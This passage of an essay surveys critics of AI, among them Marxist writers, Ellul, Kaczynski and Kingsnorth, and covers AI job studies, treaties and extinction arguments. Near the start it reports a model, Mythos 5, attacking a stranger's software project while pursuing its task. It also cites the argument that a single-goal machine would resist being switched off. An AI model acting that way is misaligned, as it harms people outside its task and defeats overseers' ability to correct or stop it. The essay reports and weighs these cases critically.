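Blix and Glimmer plausibly explain why the paperclip story appeals to people, but their explanation doesn't show that the story is false. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine with a single goal would resist being switched off. Their argument doesn't depend on a profit motive and would apply equally to a machine built by a charity.

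The UK AI Security Institute's July incident partly supports both sides. A government laboratory ran the exercise, and nobody stood to gain when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, which counts against the idea that the danger lies only in the wishes of owners. But the institute's researchers think the model acted from a drive to finish its task, and companies have a commercial reason to train for that drive because customers pay for finished work. Profit may therefore help explain where a dangerous goal comes from, even though the model pursues it in ways its owners never wanted.

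### Lovely's left-wing case for taking extinction seriously

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) combines the two explanations. *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, his cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that AI could really kill everyone and that capitalism makes this more likely. In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he writes that left-wing friends like to tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He finds this "not exactly reassuring". If one system that ruthlessly pursues a single goal has already done great harm, people have more reason to worry about building another.

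He argues that a compliant AGI would be an employer's ideal worker, since it would never tire, join a union or ask for wages. The same abilities would make it hard to control if its goals went wrong. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to build what safety researchers fear, and to build it before their competitors do. The public would share the harm from a disaster, so a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will take more risk than society would choose.

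Lovely gives examples of this pressure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff, and Altman was back within a week. Later reporting suggested that the board had acted because it distrusted Altman, not because it had an immediate fear about safety. The episode is better evidence of who controlled the company than of a clash between safety and profit.

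Lovely also answers the suspicion, common on the left, that companies promote talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful. Nearly 700 people, most of them academics, signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman and the heads of other leading AI laboratories signed, but nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM did, nor did any Meta executive. Altman's public tone brightened as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in November he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. If fear were good advertising, we would expect his warnings to have become more severe.

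Lovely also describes motives other than profit. One developer at a leading laboratory told him that its leaders sought profit mainly to raise funds, because they believed AI would make money unnecessary. Others want glory or to live forever. The AI pioneer Richard Sutton thinks humanity should not resist being succeeded by machines. A change of ownership would not remove these motives, though it might make raising billions of dollars harder for the people who have them.

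### The job studies of 2026

Employment figures so far show little sign that AI is making workers surplus, except perhaps at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

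The 19% figure compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 25%, a 19% gap would still leave employment in the exposed ones about 1% higher than at the start. The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025.

Critics disputed the original findings immediately, according to Fortune (2026). One rival explanation is that a sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, discouraged companies from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell more in jobs exposed to AI.

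Studies from other countries have mixed results. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo similarly concluded that companies have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, and much less by dismissing existing staff. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

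DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury, concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms have adopted it only modestly. But in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

These results count against any claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but Marxists don't need to make that claim. Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, points out that Marx did not expect very high unemployment to last under capitalism. Displaced workers compete for other jobs and push down wages, which makes it profitable to hire them for other work and less urgent to buy expensive robots. Liu gives the example of Amazon, which automated its warehouses while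 becoming one of the largest employers in the United States. By contrast, the economist David Ricardo, a defender of capitalism, thought machines might leave large numbers of people without work.

On Liu's reading, AI should leave most people employed but in less secure and worse paid jobs, whereas *Inhuman Power* predicts that capital will need fewer and fewer workers in the long run. The fall in entry-level hiring fits both predictions, since a company can shrink its workforce by not replacing people who leave, while the young people it turns away may find worse work elsewhere. To tell the predictions apart, researchers would have to track those young people's employment, pay and job security for several years. To assess whether AI makes workers powerless, they would also need to know whether strikes still win concessions in occupations where AI can do the work.

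### Common ownership and rival states

Marxist critics mostly want to change who owns AI and what it is for. In the interview with Justie, Dyer-Witheford calls first for "refusal", meaning strikes by gig workers, protests by technology company employees and resistance to surveillance. He thinks this would give people time and room to govern AI collectively, which would also require taking it away from its present owners. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, *Inhuman Power* ends with a society that owns AI in common, uses it as infrastructure for everyone and greatly shortens the working week. Foster wants democratic planning under socialism. The publisher of Lovely's book *Obsolete* says it offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also addresses work and the ownership of data, but it draws on Catholic teaching rather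 than class struggle.

Giving workers control of AI companies would not necessarily give it to the public. Technology workers sometimes oppose their employers' plans on moral grounds, as when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. But workers who own part of a company can have the same interest in its growth as any other investor. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. The firing had disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

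Common ownership would address the fear that a few people will use obedient machines to enrich themselves and ignore everyone else. It would do less about the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, a publicly owned one would be as deadly as one owned by Microsoft. Public owners might be more willing to delay building it, since they would suffer the consequences of a disaster, but common ownership would not guarantee a delay.

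The history of state-directed economies gives little confidence that they would. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. It also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Fear of a rival drove the Soviet state much as fear of a competitor drives a company. Marxists can answer that the Soviet Union was responding to capitalist enemies, but a socialist country that gave up private AI companies would have such enemies too.

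Foster sees more hope in China. He writes that Chinese developers concentrate on factories, hospitals and public services while American companies chase superintelligence, and that Chinese law requires companies to register their algorithms and label deepfakes. He admits that China's robots displace workers and that its military modernisation relies on AI. The contrast is also less sharp than he suggests, because DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose efficient model he praises, openly aims to build AGI. State control could make it easier for a government to keep a promise to stop developing advanced AI, since it could order its laboratories to close, but it could also make it easier to break that promise in secret, so other countries would need a way to check.

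## Anti-technology critics: Jacques Ellul and Ted Kaczynski

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that changing who owns a technology, as Marxists want to do with AI, would make little difference, because capitalist and socialist countries both adopt whatever method is most efficient. Critics who follow him regard AI as a symptom of a larger problem, which is technological society itself. They think even a safe, publicly owned AI would make that problem worse.

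Ellul (1912–1994) was a law professor in Bordeaux. He discovered Marx and Protestant Christianity in the early 1930s. Samuel Matlack recounts in *Confronting the Technological Society* (The New Atlantis) that the Vichy government dismissed Ellul in 1940, and that he helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach safety, often by arranging forged papers. His best-known book came out in France in 1954 and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*.

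### What technique is and why it grows

Ellul writes about "technique", his word for all the methods, in any part of life, that people work out by reason and choose for their efficiency. A machine is the purest example, but technique also includes army logistics, advertising, office procedures and teaching methods. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's work, describes how technique operates inside an organisation. A technician breaks a goal into steps, compares the available means by their cost and chance of success, and recommends the most efficient one. This comparison leaves little room for custom, feeling or moral scruples.

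Matlack gives the example of standardised tests in American schools. Once schools adopt the tests, teachers and officials work to raise the scores, and companies form to write and mark the tests. People lose sight of what education is for, although nobody decided that they should.

Ellul thought people could once refuse new methods. Guilds forbade some inventions, the Church judged others by religious standards, and most people preferred consuming less to working harder. These restraints weakened in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, partly because landowners fenced off common land and drove peasants into the cities, away from the communities that had supported them.

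Since then, in Ellul's account, technique has grown by its own logic. He used the term "automatism" to describe how the most efficient method displaces the others without anyone really choosing it. Unlike many critics of capitalism, he thought the profit motive could slow this process, since companies block inventions with patents and keep old machines until they have paid for themselves.

Technique also drives its own growth. Thousands of people make small improvements, and each new method creates problems that require more methods. Cars, for example, led to sprawling suburbs, congestion and accidents, and new roads meant to relieve congestion often added to it. Methods from different fields can also be combined. Ten methods can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of methods, though most combinations will be useless.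 Ellul concluded that technical progress accelerates and that no society can reverse it without collapsing.

*Technique and Control* cites AI as an example of this loss of choice because the people who build it keep insisting that nobody can stop or even slow it. Their insistence is weak evidence, since calling the race unstoppable gives a company an excuse to stay in it.

### Why Ellul thought good uses bring bad ones

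Ellul rejected the common view that technology is neutral and that a sensible society can keep the good uses and forbid the bad. He imagined a new machine that lets a factory produce more with hundreds fewer workers. A capitalist dismisses the surplus workers and expects them to find other jobs eventually. A socialist planner sends them to work in another part of the country, far from their families and friends. Both treat people as things to move around, and the harm comes from using the machine as efficiently as possible, not from misusing it.

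Ellul also used police work as an example. Methods for catching criminals work better the more people they cover, so he expected the police eventually to monitor everyone, in democracies as well as dictatorships. AI raises a similar problem, because a model that can find a security flaw for a programmer to repair can also find it for a thief to exploit.

As a general rule, though, Ellul's claim is too strong. Governments removed lead from petrol without giving up cars. A defender of Ellul could answer that refineries adopted other methods, so technique kept growing. Many of Ellul's critics complain that his defenders could give that answer whatever happened. Matlack quotes a sociologist who thought nobody could disprove the book's thesis because it was largely true by definition. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, wants people to stop talking about "Technology" with a capital T and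 examine what particular technologies do.

Ellul's claim is easier to defend if it is limited to cases where good and bad uses depend on the same ability, as they do in hacking. Refineries could take lead out of gasoline because it was an additive, but developers cannot remove the ability's bad uses and keep the good ones. They can only try to control who uses the ability and for what.

### Ellul's faith and his rejection of violence

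Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He called his forecast an extrapolation that events might disprove, and warned that it would come true if people did not "assert" themselves. He also wrote theological books as a counterweight to his sociology, and complained that nobody read the two together. In the theological books, faith in Christ gives people a position outside technique from which they can resist it. As The New Atlantis points out, critics might reply that art, sport and time in nature can also free people from technique.

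Ellul came closest to a remedy with his "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. Applied to AI, this would mean leaving some systems unbuilt even if engineers knew how to build them. He did not make clear how a whole society would come to live this way.

Ellul was much clearer about violence. In *Violence* (1969), he argues for a struggle based on faith and love that excludes both physical and psychological violence. *Anarchy and Christianity*, the Libertarian Christian Institute's review of one of his later books, quotes him as writing, "No matter what the motivation, however, I am against violence". Paul Kingsnorth, who also draws on Ellul, is closer to him on violence than Ted Kaczynski was.

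### Kaczynski and the 1995 manifesto

Kaczynski murdered three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He had been an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. In 1995 he threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. After they printed it, his family recognised the style and contacted the police. He died in prison in 2023. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) quotes the writer Stephen Hayward, who says that Kaczynski's ideas owed much to Ellul and that the two had corresponded, but that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical.

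The philosopher Ole Martin Moen thinks scholars should examine Kaczynski's ideas despite his crimes. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019), he argues that the ideas are already widely known and that exposing their errors may dissuade people who find them attractive.

Fleming (2024) studied Kaczynski's journals and letters for *Searching for Ecoterrorism* and found that he objected to technology mainly for what it does to human beings, though he is often mistaken for an environmentalist. Kaczynski believed that people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach them reasonably often. For most of human history, they met this need by finding food and shelter. In industrial countries, getting food and shelter takes little effort, so people turn to careers, sport, research or activism, which Kaczynski called "surrogate activities" and thought could never fully satisfy them.

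The manifesto also considers what would happen if computer scientists built machines that did everything better than people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read the passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil and was troubled by it before he learned that Kaczynski had written it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) calls Kaczynski's actions "murderous" and "criminally insane", but admits he sees some merit in the reasoning.

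In one scenario, people let the machines make their own decisions. They accept one decision after another because the machines decide better than they do, but nobody deliberately hands over power and the machines do not seize it. Eventually society becomes so complex that people can no longer run it themselves, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

This scenario resembles *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also describes people losing influence to machines that work as intended. It does not require a machine with a dangerous goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does. People could resist the drift by keeping up their own skills, as airline pilots do when they practise flying by hand. But practice costs money, and an organisation that skips it will usually be cheaper to run until something goes wrong.

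In the other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Since the elite no longer needs anyone's work, it can do as it likes with everyone else. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a milder one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A kind-hearted elite would feed everyone, give each person "a wholesome hobby" and offer treatment to anyone who was unhappy. Kaczynski considered even this outcome a disaster because it would reduce people to "the status of domestic animals", even if they enjoyed it, though someone who fears only extinction or poverty could regard it as a success.

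The manifesto also describes a scenario in which AI falls short of human ability but takes over most low-skilled work. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that defends technology, replied in 2023 that more people had jobs than ever before. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought in 1995 that machines were already making workers obsolete, but it doesn't address the two main scenarios, which assume machines that can do all human work.

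A better objection, from Moen, is that Kaczynski gives no argument that extinction and comfortable captivity are the only possible results. A country might, for instance, keep its powerful machines under democratic control and leave people plenty of demanding things to do. Kaczynski's confidence is also hard to reconcile with his later claim that no society can predict its own behaviour over any considerable period.

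### The theory of self-propagating systems

Kaczynski (2011) later made a more general argument in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*. He defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing or by producing new systems that share some of its traits. Animals, companies, nations and political parties are examples, whether or not their members intend them to spread. He applies natural selection to these systems, much as Dan Hendrycks later applied it to AI agents. He admits he cannot prove his propositions and offers them as plausible.

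Kaczynski begins by claiming that competition rewards short-term advantage. He imagines several small kingdoms in a forest. The kingdoms that clear the most trees can grow more food, support more people and raise larger armies. If a kingdom spares its trees out of concern for the future, its neighbours conquer it. The reckless kingdoms take over the region, destroy the forest and then collapse.

This result depends on how much caution slows growth and on how soon disaster strikes. Suppose two kingdoms start out equal, and the cautious one grows by 4% a year and the reckless one by 5%. After 50 years the reckless kingdom is 61% larger, which may not be enough for a conquest. If the reckless kingdom then runs out of wood and collapses, the cautious one is left in charge. But if the reckless kingdom grows by 10% a year, after 50 years it is more than 16 times as large as the cautious one, and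 has probably conquered it long before the wood runs out.

In *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objects that most large competitors do spend a lot preparing for rare disasters. For example, companies buy insurance, and governments store oil and vaccines. This is strong evidence against the claim that competitors cannot spend anything on foresight, but weaker evidence that they spend enough, especially on dangers that would harm everyone. A company that reduces such a danger pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit.

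Kaczynski next argues that systems grow as large as transport and communication allow. An ancient kingdom could not govern places its messengers took years to reach, but a modern company or superpower can act anywhere within hours. He therefore expects a fairly small number of worldwide systems to hold most of the power. He also expects everyone to become dependent on the present order, because those who spend resources on staying independent fall behind. He compares this to land animals losing their gills, which were a useless burden on land, and notes that whales, their descendants, can drown as a result.

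The theory is most convincing about dependence on world trade, since few countries could now make their own advanced computer chips, medicines and machinery if that trade stopped. This dependence would make a worldwide breakdown terrible, but it doesn't show that one will happen.

Kaczynski concluded that unchecked rivalry between worldwide systems will wreck the conditions they all depend on, because competitors with enormously powerful technology will push the climate, the oceans and the economy far beyond the limits within which complex life evolved. He also argued that accidents are most likely to become catastrophes in systems that are complex and tightly linked, as the world economy now is. He expected the collapse to leave little alive except bacteria, algae and similar organisms, and thought this might explain why astronomers have never picked up a signal from another civilisation.

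Hanson replies that distant parts of the world have been linked for centuries, during which the world economy has grown enormously and never shrunk by half. A total collapse would take at least 30 halvings. (Halving today's population 30 times would leave about eight people.) Hanson also points out that researchers could easily test the theory on small, complex systems of competitors, but knows of no test that supports it.

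The centuries-long record of growth is reassuring about ordinary crises such as recessions. It is less reassuring about nuclear war or superintelligence, because for most of that time nobody had a weapon that could kill most of humanity. Even so, Kaczynski is too confident when he claims that collapse is nearly certain, because a new danger has no track record to support that claim.

Kaczynski argues that competing worldwide systems could not evolve restraint as the cells of a mammal did. Those cells rarely compete destructively, but it took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of failed animals to make them so cooperative. He expects only dozens or perhaps hundreds of worldwide systems, and thinks the world could not survive many failures. But this weakens the first step of his argument. If there are too few systems for selection to produce restraint, there may also be too few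 for it to weed out restraint reliably. Much would then depend on what particular leaders and voters decided.

### Treaties and regulations that have worked

Kaczynski's theory would fail if rivals could agree to limit their competition. He answers that the leading powers had not managed to abolish war or nuclear weapons, or to limit carbon dioxide emissions. But abolition is a very high standard. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, partly because Washington and Moscow signed treaties that let each inspect the other's weapons.

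The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a clearer counterexample. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and have since cut their production and use by about 99%. The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that didn't join, so those countries could lose suppliers and customers. Competition still rewards short-term advantage, but the treaty changes which choice is advantageous. In the forest example, the equivalent would be every kingdom refusing to trade with any neighbour that cleared too many trees.

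Bank regulation works in a similar way. Kaczynski imagines a reckless savings bank that bets heavily on property, which lets it offer higher interest and draw depositors from a careful rival until the property market crashes. Regulators can reduce the careful bank's disadvantage by requiring both banks to hold enough capital to absorb losses. Such rules did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, but governments tightened them afterwards.

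Kaczynski predicts that any worldwide peace would break down because its members would quarrel once they had no common enemy and new competitors would learn to evade the rules. There is some historical evidence for this. The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against biological weapons, and New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. But a temporary agreement can still be useful. Forty years without a disaster would give people time to negotiate a better agreement or find a technical solution.

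Advanced AI would be harder to restrict by treaty than the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers could replace those chemicals at a modest cost, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a great deal of money and military power. The theory of self-propagating systems is a good guide to the obstacles an AI treaty would face, but it doesn't show that such a treaty is impossible.

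### Moen on the values behind the theory

Even if Kaczynski were right about competition, it would not follow that people should end industrial society. That conclusion also depends on a view about what makes life good. Moen argues that this view is hidden in the manifesto and very hard to defend.

Kaczynski concedes that people in primitive societies are powerless against disease, but thinks they can accept it "stoically". Moen asks why an office worker could not be equally stoic about bureaucracy. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is nobody's fault, while modern society imposes its harms on people. As Moen points out, this difference matters for assigning blame. It matters much less for comparing how well people live, since a child who dies of smallpox loses as much as one who dies of industrial pollution.

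A defender could say, and many philosophers would agree, that living under other people's power is bad in itself, even for someone healthy and comfortable. But pre-industrial people also lived under the power of chiefs, landlords and relatives. Moen notes that Kaczynski worries about oppression by bureaucracies but not by tribes.

Kaczynski admits that people may legally leave modern society and live in the wild, as he did, but claims that this opportunity has no value because society gave it to them. By this standard, nothing that industrial society gives people could count in its favour.

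Moen thinks two of Kaczynski's worries do not depend on these values: that people cannot foresee the long-term effects of a new technology, and that competition pushes them to use it before they understand it. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Julian Savulescu share these worries, although both welcome technologies that would enhance human beings. They recommend stronger institutions, more international cooperation and research on existential risk. Savulescu also supports more surveillance and social or biological methods to make people more cooperative, which Kaczynski would have hated.

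### What ending industrial society would cost

Kaczynski concludes in his manifesto that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". The main consequence would be mass starvation. Factories make the nitrogen fertiliser that grows food for roughly half of the world's 8.3 billion people. Farms also depend on tractors and pumps, and cities depend on lorries and refrigeration. In 1800, when industry had barely spread beyond Britain, the world supported about one billion people. Better seeds and farming knowledge might allow more than that to survive today, but a rapid end to industry would probably kill at least four billion people, and perhaps as many as seven billion.

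The survivors would also lead shorter lives. Moen notes that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, thanks largely to advances such as sewers, clean water, vaccines and antibiotics. Kaczynski accepted that his programme would cause great suffering and thought death preferable to a long life without purpose, but he had no right to make that choice for billions of other people.

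His later theory offers a different defence, that an early collapse would leave some people alive whereas a later one would kill everyone. If ending industry killed four billion people, it would save lives among those now living only if the chance that everyone would otherwise die was above about 48%, or 84% if it killed seven billion. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a lower figure, but would still need to show that no less destructive remedy would work. Hanson suggests that if worldwide links are the problem, it would be better to divide the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions.

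The programme would probably fail even on Kaczynski's own assumptions. Moen observes that any country that kept its industry would gain an advantage over those that gave it up, so the shutdown would have to happen everywhere at once. To stop people from rebuilding, the victors would also have to suppress scientific knowledge around the world and imprison, brainwash or kill those who had it.

The philosopher David Skrbina, who is sympathetic to Kaczynski but does not endorse his calls for violence, denies that life without modern technology would be brutish. According to the lecture outline *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, he points out that Shakespeare and Michelangelo managed without electricity or computers. This shows that people can live well with simple tools. But the world had only about half a billion people in Shakespeare's time, and the example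 does not explain how the billions who now rely on industry would survive its end.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that, unlike Kaczynski and the people behind the attacks of April 2026, wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. But if the group succeeded quickly, the loss of fertiliser would kill as many people as a violent dismantling would. Only a very slow change, over generations in which lower birth rates shrank the population, could avoid these deaths.

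Hatred of industrial society does not usually lead to murder. Fleming cites a study of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four were fatal, and Kaczynski committed three of them. Many radical environmentalists shared his hostility to industry, but they regarded all life as sacred and nature as largely cooperative, whereas Kaczynski saw nature as a violent struggle and killing as a normal part of it.

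Ellul's ethics of nonpower has a different weakness. One person can refuse to use AI without harming anybody, but that doesn't stop a company from building a more powerful system. A company or country that refuses alone is in the position of the kingdom that spared its trees. To prevent dangerous AI, those who refuse would need others to join them, under rules that stop anyone from profiting by building it anyway. Governments would have to enforce those rules, and Ellul had little faith in governments after less than a year on Bordeaux's city council.

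## Orthodox Christian critics: Paul Kingsnorth and the bishops

Paul Kingsnorth shares Ellul's lack of faith in governments. In his 2023 essay for The Free Press, he noted that more than 12,000 people had called for a moratorium on AI development and predicted that there would never be one. He thinks the danger is spiritual and asks people to respond with self-denial. He has a wide Christian readership, but he does not speak for the Orthodox churches, whose bishops mostly tell believers to use AI with care.

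### From environmental activism to Orthodoxy

In *The Cross and the Machine*, Kingsnorth recalls that as a teenage atheist he signed a church visitors' book as Satan. He then spent years as an environmental activist and came to believe that people were wrecking the planet because they accepted no limits on what they consumed. He thought earlier cultures had learned limits from religion, and concluded that the damage had a spiritual cause that neither politics nor technology could remove. He later applied the same reasoning to AI.

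The historical part of this argument is too sweeping. Religion may teach restraint, but it has not reliably produced it. Medieval Christians cleared much of western Europe's forest, and prehistoric hunters helped drive many large mammals to extinction, though neither group lived in a secular culture.

Kingsnorth practised Zen Buddhism for several years, then joined a Wiccan coven, where he says he discovered that magic "works". He became a Christian after a dream about Jesus and an overwhelming experience of love at a school concert. According to The American Conservative, he was baptised on 6 January 2021 in the River Shannon, near his home in Ireland. He joined the Romanian Orthodox Church.

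Kingsnorth admits he cannot explain his conversion rationally and sees no point in arguing about it. By the time he wrote about AI, he was already convinced that spirits exist and that some are dangerous. Readers who do not share that conviction need some other reason to think a spirit is at work in computers.

### The four questions

Kingsnorth organises the 2023 essay around four questions. He first asks why digital technology feels so revolutionary, and answers that people are sensing the birth of AI. His main example is a conversation between the columnist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, which told Roose that it loved him and wanted to be alive. Kingsnorth thought the exchange read like "some being struggling to be born".

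A language model can produce such lines without wanting anything, because its training text includes many stories about machines that want to be free. Roose had also encouraged a dark answer by asking Sydney about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people hide.

The second question is why people build machines they fear. Kingsnorth thinks economic motives cannot fully explain why. He turns to the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who described every tool as an extension of a human ability, as a club extends the fist or a wheel the legs. In 1964 McLuhan predicted that electronic media would eventually extend consciousness. Kingsnorth infers that digital technology differs in kind from earlier inventions.

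Hendrycks and Lovely both blame competition. This is a simpler answer to the second question because it does not require a spiritual motive, though it does not rule one out.

The third question is whether talk of dark powers might be more than a metaphor. Kingsnorth draws on the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked AI developers why they continued work they thought might end in calamity. Klein reported that many felt a responsibility to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Kingsnorth points out that to usher means to guide someone somewhere, and asks who is being guided. He also quotes transhumanists who say they are building God, and Ray Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists.

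The word "usher" is not enough to support Kingsnorth's reading, because it comes from Klein's summary rather than from a developer, and people also usher in things that did not already exist, such as a new year. The quotations about building God even count against his reading, because someone who claims to be making a god claims to be making something new. They are better evidence that some technologists have religious ambitions, a more modest claim that Epstein makes without believing in spirits.

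### What Kingsnorth takes from Steiner

Several readers told Kingsnorth to read Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian founder of anthroposophy, a spiritual movement. In a 1919 lecture in Zurich, Steiner described three beings who act on human history. Lucifer draws people away from the material world towards pure spirit. Ahriman, whom Steiner named after a Zoroastrian demon, draws them towards matter, calculation and machines. Christ resists both extremes and brings them together. Steiner expected Ahriman to appear in physical form early in the third millennium.

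In 1986 a computer scientist named David Black argued that as people connected more computers to each other, the network would become a body that Ahriman could inhabit.

Kingsnorth writes, "I don't buy Steiner's theology", and an Orthodox Christian could hardly accept it. In Steiner's scheme, Christ is one of three spiritual beings and keeps the other two in balance. Orthodox Christians believe that Christ is God and that the devil is one of his fallen creatures.

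Kingsnorth keeps the image of Ahriman as a cold, calculating spirit that needs people to build it a body. In his account, the internet is its nervous system, cobalt and silicon are its flesh, and its mind grows out of what people pour into their screens. The last detail is partly literal, since companies train AI on what people have written online.

A network's resemblance to a body does not show that anything lives in the network. A character in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851) says that electricity has turned the world into "a great nerve", but no spirit is known to have inhabited the telegraph.

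In his 2025 book, Kingsnorth connects the same idea with the Antichrist. He writes that every culture has a throne at its heart, and that something "is crawling towards the throne", according to Christianity Today's *One Machine to Rule Them All*. The investor Peter Thiel instead uses the Antichrist to warn against people who would stop AI. Kingsnorth's website quotes a review that calls Kingsnorth "the anti-Thiel".

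### Milder and stricter self-denial

The fourth question is how to live with all this, and Kingsnorth's answer is ascesis, the Christian practice of self-discipline or self-denial, which he wants people to extend to technology. This fits his diagnosis that the power behind the machines works through people's attention and desires, since people who govern their desires would be harder for it to influence.

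In the milder form, people decide which technologies they will use and keep to their decision. Kingsnorth has no smartphone, refuses to scan QR codes and turns his computer off at weekends. He and his family moved from England to Ireland so they could afford land, grow food and homeschool their children.

The stricter form is for people who think moderation is no longer enough. They destroy their smartphones, give up the internet for good and form a community with others who have done the same. Kingsnorth likens these people to desert hermits and those who practise the milder form to lay preachers. He lets each person judge when to move from one form to the other.

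The answer to the third question determines which form makes sense. Sensible limits may be enough if the trouble is distraction and surveillance, but Kingsnorth says moderation "is not going to cut it" if people are helping to build a body for a demon. He takes the demon seriously but still publishes online. He admits this is imperfect and says he is testing how much freedom is possible rather than trying to live a pure life.

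### *Against the Machine* and the writers' pledge

*Against the Machine* (2025) places AI at the end of a much longer history. Kingsnorth argues that healthy cultures rest on four things, "past, people, place and prayer", and that modern society has replaced them with science, the self, sex and the screen. He blames both market liberals and the progressive left for this. He thinks the West is already dead and proposes that people build small communities at its edges. He borrows a distinction between "raw" barbarians, who live wholly outside a state's control, and "cooked" ones, who live inside it without accepting its values, as most of his readers would have to.

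In early 2026 Kingsnorth started a campaign against the use of AI in writing. In *Writers Against AI*, he asks fellow writers to pledge not to use AI in their writing, not to support writers who do, and to support writers, illustrators, editors and others whose work is entirely human-made. Signing up requires only agreement. The campaign has no funds or staff, only a set of free logos that supporters can print in their books.

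Kingsnorth has a personal grievance against Anthropic, which used pirated copies of four of his books. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The four books include his novel *Alexandria*, which is set a thousand years from now. In it, an apparently superintelligent machine called Wayland persuades people to leave their bodies and live for ever as digital minds, reasoning that a world without human bodies would have no war, murder or pollution.

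The novel shows how much Kingsnorth's fear differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's. Wayland is compassionate, and the people it uploads never suffer. Kingsnorth still regards the uploading as the end of humanity, because he thinks that to be human is to have a body, belong to a particular place and die. Someone who cared only about survival and happiness might call it a success, if the uploaded people's minds survived.

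Kingsnorth also avoids the mistake that Harper and Weatherby call remainder humanism, which is to define what is human by what machines can't do. He expects AI to write serious novels soon and concedes that many may be better than human ones. He still objects, because telling stories is something people do together, and better novels would not replace that shared activity.

The pledges are hard to apply because search engines, spelling checkers and publishers' offices increasingly rely on AI. Kingsnorth promises only not to "consciously" engage with it. Readers who want to avoid writers who use AI often won't be able to identify them. The campaign may have more effect by encouraging people to say openly how they work. One author commented on Kingsnorth's page that Search Press, a British publisher, now asks all its authors whether they want to print a statement that they used no AI.

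### What evidence can test

Researchers can test several of Kingsnorth's claims without assuming that spirits exist. He says, for example, that people are becoming dependent on digital systems, so that it is harder each year to bank, park or deal with an official without them. To test this, they could count how many services people can still use without a smartphone or an internet connection.

Another is that people lose skills they hand to machines. Kingsnorth's evidence is anecdotal. For example, a professor of English literature told him that students can no longer read whole novels. Better evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study of experienced doctors at four clinics who had begun to use AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When these doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the clinics introduced it. The result fits Kingsnorth's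 claim, but the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have contributed.

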